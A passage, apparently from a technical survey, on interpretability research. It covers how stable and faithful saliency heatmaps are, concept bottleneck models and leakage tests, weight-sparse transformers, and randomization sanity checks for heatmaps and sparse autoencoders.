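The second derivative of Softplus is at most $\beta/4$, so halving $\beta$ halves the ceiling if the weights stay the same size. Softplus differs most from ReLU at zero, by $\ln 2/\beta$, or about 0.07 when $\beta = 10$. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy held steady with $\beta$ at 5 or 10 and dropped slightly at lower values. Earlier work had used Softplus only while computing the explanation. That avoids retraining, but the heatmap then describes a slightly different network from the one that makes the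 decisions.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step, also lowers the ceiling. In a two-layer network, halving all the weights cuts the ceiling to an eighth or less. The method adds almost no computation, and many developers already use it to improve accuracy on new data. Dombrowski and colleagues found that moderate weight decay made heatmaps more stable at comparable accuracy, while strong weight decay drastically reduced accuracy. They also proved a version of the guarantee for ReLU networks.

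A more direct method adds a curvature penalty to the ordinary training loss $\mathcal L_0$:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_0 + \zeta \sum_{x} \lVert H(x)\rVert_F^2$$

Here $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty and the sum runs over the training records. Computing the Hessian exactly would take one backward pass, the calculation that produces a gradient, for every number in the input, or 3,072 passes for one CIFAR-10 image. A faster estimate starts with a vector $v$ of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. One backward pass gives $v^{\top}\nabla f$, and a second gives its gradient, $Hv$. The average squared length of $Hv$ approaches $\lVert H\rVert_F^2$ over many draws of $v$.

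The penalty doesn't work in a ReLU network, because the second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, where they don't exist. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore applied it to networks with Softplus activations. The penalty is also computed only at the training records, while the bound requires low curvature along the whole path.

They measured the combined effect of Softplus, weight decay and the penalty by adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images and correlating each new heatmap with the original heatmap. The noise had a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the input range.

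| Heatmap method | Ordinary network | With all three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Integrated gradients averages slopes along a line from a baseline to the input. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation pass scores backwards through the network under modified rules. All five methods improved, and the plain gradient improved most. But the experiment used random noise, so it doesn't directly measure how stable the heatmaps are under changes chosen to do the most damage.

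### Protecting the top of the ranking

People usually look at the few highest scores in a heatmap, and a small overall change can reorder them. Suppose hours scores 0.50 and schooling scores 0.48. If hours loses 0.02 and schooling gains 0.02, they change places. The same shift would not reorder scores of 0.70 and 0.28.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, designed a training method called R2ET around these gaps. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the scores of two features and $H_i$ and $H_j$ are their rows of the Hessian, then to first order the average gap within a distance $\epsilon$ of the input is at least

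$$h_i(x) - h_j(x) - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\lVert H_i(x) - H_j(x)\rVert_2$$

The ranking is therefore safer when the gap is large and the curvature small. With features numbered from the highest score to the lowest, R2ET minimises the following loss, averaged over the training records:

$$\mathcal L_0 - \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}\left(h_i(x) - h_j(x)\right) + \lambda_2 \lVert H(x)\rVert_2$$

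The extra terms need two backward passes per example at each training step. Searching for the most damaging change to every example would multiply the work by the number of search steps.

Chen and colleagues altered inputs to disturb the ranking of features and measured the percentage of top features that stayed at the top. They used the top 8 features for three tables of personal records (Adult, Bank and COMPAS) and the top 50 for images (MNIST and CIFAR-10) and graphs (ADHD and BP).

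| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 69.4 |
| Softplus only | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 | 68.7 |
| R2ET | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| R2ET without the curvature term | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 70.9 |

R2ET helped a lot on MNIST and ADHD. On all three tabular datasets, though, switching the activation function to Softplus worked better than full R2ET. On Bank, R2ET also did worse than ordinary training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to R2ET optimising a stand-in for the average gap, which doesn't always produce the largest gap. A lender with data like Adult's should probably try Softplus first.

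### Training on outputs around each record

ATEX, a method from Tang and colleagues, shapes a network's slopes without computing second derivatives. It fine-tunes a trained network $f$ into a new network $g$.

1. Compute the SmoothGrad heatmap at a training record $x$ and treat it as a direction.
2. Move a short distance along that direction, to $x^i$.
3. From $x^i$, move a short distance at right angles to the direction, to $x^p$.
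4. Train $g$ to give the same output at $x^p$ as $f$ gives at $x^i$.

With $\ell$ as the loss for a mismatch between two outputs, the full loss for one record is

$$\ell(g(x), f(x)) + \alpha \sum_{x^i}\sum_{x^p} \ell(g(x^p), f(x^i))$$

This works because if the output doesn't change when the input moves at right angles to a direction, the gradient points along that direction. ATEX in effect supplies target outputs for points off the data, where ordinary training supplies none.

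Fine-tuning also builds the averaged heatmap into the new network, $g$. If the original network $f$ depends on something at right angles to the SmoothGrad direction, fine-tuning weakens that dependence in $g$. The explanation may then be accurate for $g$ but wrong for $f$, so the bank would have to use $g$ to make its decisions.

Tang and colleagues compared ATEX with networks that only used Softplus, under deliberate changes to the input. In one Fashion-MNIST test with the largest changes, the rank correlation between old and new heatmaps was 0.686 with ATEX and 0.536 with Softplus alone, and the overlap of top features was 0.702 against 0.484. ATEX did better in nearly every comparison, but in one MNIST test with small changes its overlap was lower, at 0.699 against 0.732. As they strengthened ATEX, accuracy fell from about 88 to 87 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and hardly changed on MNIST.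 They tested small networks with two convolutional layers on simple grey images, so the results may not carry over to larger networks.

### Robust training combined with smoothing

Adversarial training is a standard method for making a network's predictions robust. At each step, the developer searches for the small change to the input that most increases the network's error, then trains on the changed input. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) studied how adversarial training affects heatmaps and found a trade-off.

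Adversarial training concentrated the heatmaps on fewer pixels and made them more stable under random noise. But it worsened relative output stability, which compares the change in a heatmap with the change in the network's raw class scores. Heatmaps could therefore change noticeably while the class scores barely moved.

To reduce this problem, Bhusal and colleagues blurred the activations inside the network. If $A$ is the grid of activations after an early layer, the added block computes

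$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(G_\sigma(A))$$

where $G_\sigma$ blurs each channel of the grid and the convolution learns how to recombine the blurred channels. The original activations also pass through unchanged, so the network keeps its fine detail. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, after the slash, relative output stability for the plain gradient, where lower is better. ImageNette is a set of ten easily recognised classes from ImageNet.

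| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 / 11.03 | 79.9 / 13.12 | 80.3 / 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 2.33 | 80.5 / 2.55 | 80.8 / 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 / 2.74 | 70.8 / 2.88 | 66.6 / 2.77 |

Blurring recovered some of the lost stability, though very little on CIFAR-10, and ordinary training still did best on this measure. The main results for integrated gradients have the same order, but a later table in the paper gives a different value for CIFAR-10, which would put blurring ahead of ordinary training there. Blurring also made the network much less accurate. On ImageNette, the blurred network misclassified about a third of the test images, compared with fewer than 4 per cent for the ordinary network.

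Bhusal and colleagues also showed heatmaps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The heatmaps from the blurred network were chosen as the easiest to understand by 58 per cent of the students, and those from the ordinary network by 15 per cent. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, these preferences are evidence that the heatmaps are plausible but can't establish that they are faithful. A separate test removed highly scored pixels and measured the loss of accuracy. Blurring improved the results in some cases and worsened them in others.

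### Preserving the internal activations

Tests that remove pixels have a similar weakness to the three functions, because very different explanations can produce the right outputs. Zhang and Mcmillan (2025) showed this in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* by searching directly for heatmaps that score as well as possible on the insertion test. This test keeps the highest-scored pixels of an image, replaces the rest, and measures how confident the network remains in its prediction.

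With no other constraint, the search reached an insertion score of 0.849 for ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method. But the heatmaps were noisy. When the researchers ran the search on completely black images, it still found an explanation for the chosen class 93 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the network. The selected pixels had raised the network's confidence by triggering activations unrelated to the original image.

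Zhang and Mcmillan therefore also require the activations to stay close to their original values. At each step of the search, they compare every unit's activation on the altered image with its activation on the original, and block the parts of the update that would widen the difference. The strictest version blocks movement in both directions, and the loosest only stops inactive units from switching on. A search takes 100 steps at each of five levels of pixel removal, or about 500 backward passes per image.

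Three of the four versions wrongly produced explanations for at most 0.4 per cent of the black images. The fourth, which stopped active units from weakening but let activations rise freely, did so for more than 93 per cent of them on two older networks, AlexNet and VGG16. The constraint lowered the insertion score, but the loosest version still scored 0.626 on ResNet50, higher than the existing methods. On VGG16, the strictest version reduced the average squared change in activations from 3.62 to 0.55.

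Zhang and Mcmillan's method rules out many explanations that an interpreter could otherwise reach by making the network behave differently than it did on the original image. It does not guarantee similar heatmaps for similar inputs. Zhang and Mcmillan tested only image networks with ReLU-like activations, and they call preserved activations a proxy for preserving the computation.

### Choosing the interpreter at random

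An auditor can also pick an interpreter at random instead of committing to one in advance. Suppose she has five interpreters of different kinds, and somebody has tuned the network to give misleading explanations under two of them. A random pick has a 60 per cent chance of getting one that still works. If she makes three independent picks, the chance that all three are compromised is $0.4^3$, or 6.4 per cent.

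This calculation assumes that the interpreters fail independently, but related ones may not. Anders and colleagues found that one altered network could mislead several gradient-based methods at once. The auditor should also make the draw after the bank hands over its final network, and record it so that someone else can repeat the audit. When she compares two applicants, she should use the same interpreter for both, because otherwise the difference between their charts may come from the interpreters.

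The random noise in SmoothGrad is not a substitute. With enough noisy copies of the input, the averaged explanation comes out nearly the same every time, so someone preparing the network can predict it.

If the auditor has enough compute to run all five interpreters, she should, because choosing among them at random only saves computation. She could also combine their results. Dombrowski and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Rieger and Hansen that combining several methods often makes explanations more robust to altered inputs.

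### The problem of the constant heatmap

The main objection to judging interpreters by stability alone is that an interpreter can pass every stability test by returning the same heatmap for every input, just as another could by always returning "schooling". A constant heatmap would keep 100 per cent of its top features in the test by Chen and colleagues. R2ET's gap term would also reward a constant heatmap if it scored a few features far above the rest, though not if it scored all features equally.

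A constant heatmap is sometimes correct. For example, a linear model has the same slopes at every input, so its gradient heatmap should be constant. A stability score can't distinguish this heatmap from a constant one produced by an interpreter that ignores the network.

Stability is still necessary. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, slight noise reduced the correlation between gradient heatmaps to 0.32. If the bank's heatmaps were this unstable, a regulator who saw different ones for two applicants couldn't tell whether the network had treated the applicants differently. But a designer also needs evidence of sensitivity. Zhang and Mcmillan tested for sensitivity by replacing a network's layers with random values one after another. In their example, the heatmap for a photograph of a sea lion gradually lost its focus on the animal.

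The regulator could ask the bank for both kinds of evidence. If the bank's heatmaps barely change when she adds noise to the records, she should also compare the heatmaps of two networks known to work differently, such as A and B. Plain gradients would pass this test because they credit sex in one network and hours in the other, while projected gradients would fail because they are identical for both.

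## Networks built or trained to match their explanations

A designer can build a network that has to compute its explanation on the way to its output. Another option is to train an ordinary network until its heatmaps resemble ones that people have approved. Both methods change the network itself instead of explaining a finished one, so they can reduce its accuracy or require more computing power.

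### Predicting through named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts. The first, $g$, turns the input into scores for concepts that people have named, $\hat c = g(x)$. The second, $f$, receives only those scores and computes the output, $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. To convert an ordinary network, they resized one layer to have one unit per concept and added a loss that penalizes the difference between each unit's output and its concept's label. Every training example needs a label for each concept, but the finished network needs only the input.

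In one X-ray task, a network scores ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and then grades the severity of arthritis in the knee from those scores. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can correct that score and recompute the grade. She couldn't do this with a network that outputs concepts alongside the grade, because changing a concept there has no effect on the grade.

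In independent training, the two parts learn separately, with $f$ trained on the true concept labels. In sequential training, $f$ learns from the scores of an already trained $g$. In joint training, both parts learn at once, and a weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concept loss counts relative to the loss on the final output. The table gives the root mean square error for the arthritis grade and the percentage of birds misclassified in a second task with 200 species and 112 concepts.

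| Training | X-ray grade error | Bird species error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bottleneck cost nothing on X-rays. On birds, joint training gave up 2.4 percentage points and the other two methods more than six.

A concept bottleneck explains only the step from concepts to output, since $g$, which predicts the concepts from the input, is still an ordinary network. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so $g$ could recognise the species and return its usual wing colour without using the wings.

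### Concept leakage

Suppose the bank builds a network with the concept "steady employment". Men with steady jobs score 0.93 and women with steady jobs score 0.91. Both scores count as "yes", so the concept is perfectly accurate, but the second part of the network can recover the applicant's sex from the second decimal place. This is called concept leakage, which means that a concept's score carries information not covered by its name.

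Leakage arises easily because a score contains more detail than a yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the scores as a projection of the input that preserves some of its structure. Joint training rewards any extra detail that improves the final output. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts describes. Training can put that information into the score for tumour grade. If a clinician then corrects the grade, the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to grade.

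### Tests for leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure how much more a learned score reveals about the output label $y$ than the true concept does. For concept $i$, the concepts-task leakage is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

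For example, suppose the label is "yes" if either of two concepts is true, and each concept is independently true half the time. Knowing whether concept 1 is true removes about 38 per cent of the uncertainty about the label. Suppose the learned score for concept 1 is 0.9 when the concept is true, 0.4 when only concept 2 is true, and 0.1 when both are false. A cut-off of 0.5 always predicts concept 1 correctly, but the score alone also determines the label, so the leakage is about 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. The score also contains information about concept 2, which a companion measure, interconcept leakage, would detect.

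*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage differently, as the information the scores add about the label once all the yes-or-no concepts are known. The example has no leakage by this definition, because the two true concepts already determine the label. The definition covers information missing from the whole set of concepts, but not information about one concept stored in another concept's score. An auditor who wants to know which concept the network used needs a test that detects both.

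*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) offers a test for leakage that doesn't require estimating mutual information. It trains simple classifiers to predict the label from the first few concepts, once with the learned scores and once with the true values. If the learned scores work better, they leak. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested their own leakage measure on mostly synthetic data and found that its stability varied with the choice of classifier.

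An auditor can also replace every score with the concept's true value and measure the accuracy again. In the example, the accuracy of a network that uses only the score for concept 1 would fall from 100 to 75 per cent, because the network would miss every case in which only concept 2 is true. Parisini and colleagues compared two real networks that both predicted about 99 per cent of concepts and labels correctly. With the true concepts inserted, one network lost no accuracy, while the other was 30 percentage points less accurate than a second part trained on true concepts. Such a drop reveals leakage, but a network can have leakage even if its accuracy doesn't fall.

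A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs and reports concepts-task leakage of 0.05 to 0.11 for three of them and 0.0017 for the fourth. The fourth scores so low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. An auditor should therefore check that the output depends on the concepts before measuring what they leak.

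### Repairs and what they cost

The most reliable fix is to train the two parts independently and round every score to yes or no before $f$ receives it. This leaves no room for hidden detail, but it discards the network's uncertainty about each concept, and accuracy falls if the concepts don't cover the task. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts, the best accuracy a classifier could reach from the true values of the remaining concepts fell from 100 to 84 per cent on birds and by about as much on skin lesions.

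Networks that keep soft scores leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons when concepts were missing, and in 7 of 9 when $f$ was linear but the true relation between concepts and label was nonlinear. Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend training several classifiers on the true concepts before building anything. If only a flexible classifier does well, a linear $f$ will encourage leakage. If none does well, the designer should add concepts or not use a bottleneck for that task. Raising $\lambda$ reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, and a very high $\lambda$ can stop the network from learning the task.

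Some designs accept leakage to gain accuracy. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. On the bird data, their accuracy stayed essentially the same when up to 90 per cent of the concepts were missing, which suggests that their predictions depended little on the named concepts.

### Transformers with few connections

A concept bottleneck needs people to name the concepts in advance, and nobody can do that for everything a language model computes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with nearly all their weights set to zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, and they gradually kept fewer until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in a thousand.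 Each unit then has few connections, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many units.

The models were tested on 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every other unit was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models with few zero weights) that predicted text equally well. The complete circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention component copies the type to the end of the string.

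Another circuit decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. They found this error in the full model and in dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way. They hope to build one as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020.

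Most individual weights remain unexplained even in sparse models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero, had a language model write a rule for when that weight mattered, and tested the rule on new text. The rules held reliably for 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense ones. These rules describe when a weight matters but don't fully explain what it does.

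### Small circuits that the network does not use

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits but found that the search for them can return a circuit the model doesn't use. In one test, the search had to find a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

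Another test used sentences with two names, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. During the search, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When Drori then tried sentences in which both names had the same gender, the full model got 81 per cent right, but many of the circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability. As with networks A and B, the search data could not distinguish between two rules.

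Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. The search also set unused units to zero instead of their average activation, which made the circuits smaller but, Drori thinks, perhaps less faithful. The 16-fold reduction therefore still needs confirmation with a search that checks faithfulness as well as size.

Removing weights from a finished network would take much less computation than sparse training, but it doesn't seem to bring the same benefit. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from an image transformer and retrained it to recover accuracy. In the original network, the circuit for one class of image took up 15 per cent of the nodes on average. In the main pruned versions, it took up 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more. The pruned circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout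 the network.

### Training towards an approved heatmap

A designer who wants to keep an ordinary network can add a term to its training loss that compares the heatmap $h(x)$ with an approved map $M(x)$:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_0 + \lambda\, d(h(x), M(x))$$

Here $d$ measures the disagreement between the two maps. In an early version, "Right for the Right Reasons" (2017), Ross and colleagues had experts mark the features that should not matter, then penalised the gradient on those features. The bank could mark sex as one of them. In a linear model, the gradient for sex is the weight on sex, so the penalty would directly reduce the model's use of it.

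*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with adversarial training. Its method, EGAT, trains an image network to keep both its prediction and its heatmap stable under small harmful changes to the input. Another term in the training loss pulls the heatmap towards a guide map. By default, the guide is a greyscale copy of the photograph, which avoids human labelling but means that nobody has approved the guide.

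Each cell in the table gives the result without the guide-map term and then with it, in per cent or percentage points. "Region removed" is the fall in the network's confidence when the highlighted region is missing (higher is better). "Region only" is the fall when only that region remains (lower is better). The numbered locations are wildlife cameras.

| Photographs | Accuracy under attack | Region removed | Region only |
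|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 97.3 / 98.2 | 3.4 / 9.7 | 23.7 / 1.4 |
| LabelMe | 55.7 / 55.7 | 26.3 / 19.7 | 8.2 / 13.8 |
| SUN09 | 55.2 / 52.2 | 23.5 / 16.4 | 25.2 / 34.2 |
| VOC2007 | 47.6 / 45.2 | 24.8 / 25.7 | 19.3 / 29.6 |
| Location 38 | 54.3 / 54.5 | 63.5 / 62.8 | 30.8 / 26.3 |
| Location 43 | 49.6 / 48.3 | 60.5 / 57.0 | 41.9 / 65.5 |
| Location 46 | 42.8 / 42.4 | 37.7 / 58.4 | 33.1 / 52.1 |
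| Location 100 | 62.4 / 55.3 | 59.7 / 86.5 | 43.2 / 51.3 |

EGAT is far more robust than ordinary training, which reached only 38.5 per cent under attack on Caltech101 and less than 17 per cent on the other sets. But nearly all of that gain remains without the guide map. The guide map's effect on interpretability was mixed. It improved the "region removed" measure on four of the eight sets and the "region only" measure on two, although Chen and colleagues conclude that it significantly improves interpretability.

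### Whether the reasoning changes or only the heatmap

Noppel and Wressnegger object that training a network to match an approved explanation resembles deliberately altering a network to make its explanations misleading. They ask whether such training teaches the network to avoid an unwanted cue or accidentally forges the explanation. They leave the question open and report no experiment on it.

The worry is justified in principle because, as in the earlier example of a single unit, a network can use sex while its slope for sex is zero. With $s$ again 0 or 1 for the two sexes, let part of the bank's network compute

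$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2s - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2s - 1.5)$$

This function equals 0 when $s = 0$ and 1 when $s = 1$, so it passes on the applicant's sex unchanged. The output rises only between those values, so its slope is zero at both, and a penalty on the slope with respect to sex would be zero on every record.

To tell whether training has changed how a network decides or only its heatmap, an auditor needs data in which the unwanted cue is no longer correlated with the label. Suppose a cue matches a yes-or-no label in 90 per cent of the training data, with both labels equally common. A network that uses only the cue will have an accuracy of about 50 per cent if she randomises the cue and 10 per cent if she reverses it. A network that ignores the cue will do equally well on the original, randomised and reversed data. Reversing the cue is more informative than blanking it out, because blanking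 out part of an image can lower accuracy simply by making the image look odd. For the bank, she would need records in which sex is not correlated with hours or occupation, as well as records with the sex field switched, because a network that stops using one field may rely more on another that carries the same information.

The EGAT experiments include weaker tests, which use photographs from a different collection. A network trained on Caltech101 and tested on LabelMe reached 38.2 per cent accuracy with EGAT and 28.1 per cent with ordinary training. But on VOC2007, ordinary training did slightly better, at 48.0 per cent against 46.6. These results can't show that a particular cue lost its influence, because collections differ in many ways and EGAT includes several terms besides the guide map.

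A comparison that changed only the guide map provides better evidence. When Chen and colleagues replaced the greyscale copies with maps labelled by people, accuracy rose from 46.6 to 56.8 per cent on VOC2007 and also improved on the other two unfamiliar collections. If the term affected only the heatmaps, better maps should not have improved the predictions. Some of the network's reasoning therefore probably changed, although the comparison doesn't identify which cues it stopped using.

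Each wildlife camera stays in one place, so a network could learn to use the background as a cue for the animals common there. Researchers could test this directly by pasting animals from one location onto the background of another and checking whether the predictions follow the animal or the background. Chen and colleagues instead trained and tested within each location, where a network that relies on the background can still do well.

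## Random networks as a control

A random control can test an interpreter's sensitivity even when no one knows how the trained network decides. If the explanation of a random network looks as good as that of the trained one, its apparent quality must come from something other than training, such as the input, the architecture or the interpreter.

Heatmaps of photographs are especially prone to looking convincing without reflecting how the network decides. People expect the network to use the bird when it predicts "bird", so an outline of the bird looks like a good explanation. An edge detector, a simple filter that traces the outlines in an image, can produce that outline without access to any network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared an edge detector's output with heatmaps of the same photographs and found some of them strikingly similar.

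### The original test for heatmaps

Adebayo and colleagues started with a trained image network and its heatmap for one image. They replaced the last layer's parameters with random values, computed the heatmap again and compared it with the original. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until the whole network was random. In a separate version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained, to find out which layers each heatmap depended on.

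The researchers compared heatmaps by eye and with several similarity measures. Rank correlation measures how similarly two heatmaps rank the pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the patterns in small patches. Some heatmaps also give negative scores to pixels that count against a class, so they calculated rank correlation with and without the signs.

| Heatmap method | What happened as the layers became random |
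|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed, so it passed |
| GradCAM | Changed, so it passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed, so it failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Hardly changed, so it failed |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signed rank correlation fell to about zero, but the image stayed visible |

GradCAM produces a heatmap that scores regions of an image using the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided GradCAM multiplies this heatmap by the one from guided backpropagation.

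The last row is awkward because, in one example, a person could still make out the bird after several blocks of layers were randomized. Much of this comes from multiplying the slopes by the input. The background of an MNIST digit is all zeros, so the product is zero there whatever the slopes are, and the digit stands out in the heatmap of any network.

A second experiment randomised the data instead of the parameters. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on training images of digits and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, much as it would for a properly trained network. If a heatmap of a CT scan looked much the same after the network was trained on random diagnoses, it would not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

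### Why more change is not always better

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argued against ranking interpreters by their scores on this test, because the results contradicted those of another test. Guided backpropagation does badly when layers are made random. But when they replaced the 30 highest-scored patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

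Part of the explanation is that noise scores well. SSIM multiplies two factors, and the one that matters here is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two heatmaps in a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01. Two heatmaps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is 0.01/2.01, or 0.005. An informative heatmap that keeps some of its pattern, with a covariance of 0.5, gets 1.01/2.01, or 0.50. Lower counts as better in this test, so the noise wins easily.

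Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which may partly explain their success. Slight noise in an image can also change a gradient heatmap a lot, so a designer should measure how much the heatmap varies when the parameters are left unchanged before attributing any change to randomizing them.

The other part of the explanation is that a network with random upper layers still has trained lower layers. Binder and colleagues write it as $f(x) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $\theta_R$ are the random parameters above it. If $\phi$ does not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, whatever the value of $\theta_R$, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake out both before and after randomisation. They saw this in VGG16, where relevance propagation still left out water and grass after they had randomised everything above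 layer 12.

Large activations also tend to remain influential. If two groups of units in the last trained layer are the same size, but activations in one are at least ten times those in the other, and the next layer's weights are random with mean zero, the weaker group's contribution to the sum has at most about a 3 per cent chance of matching the stronger group's in sign and equalling or exceeding it in magnitude. Regions of the image that activate units strongly will therefore usually dominate the heatmap, regardless of the layers above.

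Some architectures, such as ResNet-34, carry even more information past a randomised layer because their skip connections copy activations around it unchanged. When the researchers randomised a single layer near ResNet-34's output, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained strongly correlated with the old ones, and the heatmap barely changed. This was the correct result because the network's behaviour had barely changed either, but a ranking that rewards dissimilar heatmaps would penalise it.

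Binder and colleagues agree that an explanation should change when the parameters change. They would use the test only to detect whether it changes at all, not to choose between two methods whose explanations both change. They also suggest comparing only the parts of the image that the trained layers respond to, or first removing the contribution of the skip connections. These refinements depend on the architecture, so they would make the test much less general. Randomising layers from the input upwards might avoid large activations, but they did not develop this into a test.

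The result also depends on how the explanations are compared. Binder and colleagues cite a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly in which integrated gradients passes when the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), rank correlation for integrated gradients fell nearly to zero once the last layer was randomised and stayed there, so randomising the remaining layers added no information on that measure.

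The choice of images can also affect the result. If each photograph contains one object on a plain background, heatmaps for a trained and a random network may both highlight the object because there is little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network was trained to name the shape and another to name the digit, and both were compared with a random network. For the trained networks, heatmaps from the plain gradient and from guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label. The random network's heatmaps looked different. Guided backpropagation therefore passed this test, although it had failed the original one in 2018.

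### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

An SAE can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to check, so researchers usually have a language model read passages where a feature is active and describe the feature. The model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages. Accurate predictions give the feature a high automated interpretability score.

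Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on what the transformer has learned. They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained further SAEs on three kinds of untrained or scrambled model:

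- Pythia as it was before its first training step.
- Pythia with every parameter replaced by random values that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones in each matrix.
- The same, but with the trained embeddings kept. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model.

In the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that the scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

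In a fourth comparison, Heap and colleagues kept the trained parameters but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, and the scores dropped almost to chance. In the fully random models, a token such as "bank" also had a meaningless embedding, but it was the same every time. That consistency seems to be enough for an SAE to find a feature for "bank", and such a feature is easy to describe, so it appears meaningful.

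Random layers can preserve this structure. If an embedding $x = Dz$ is a sum of a few features, with most entries of $z$ equal to zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions in $WD$ are new, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random layers with ReLU units may even make activations look sparser. They leave open which effect dominates in transformers.

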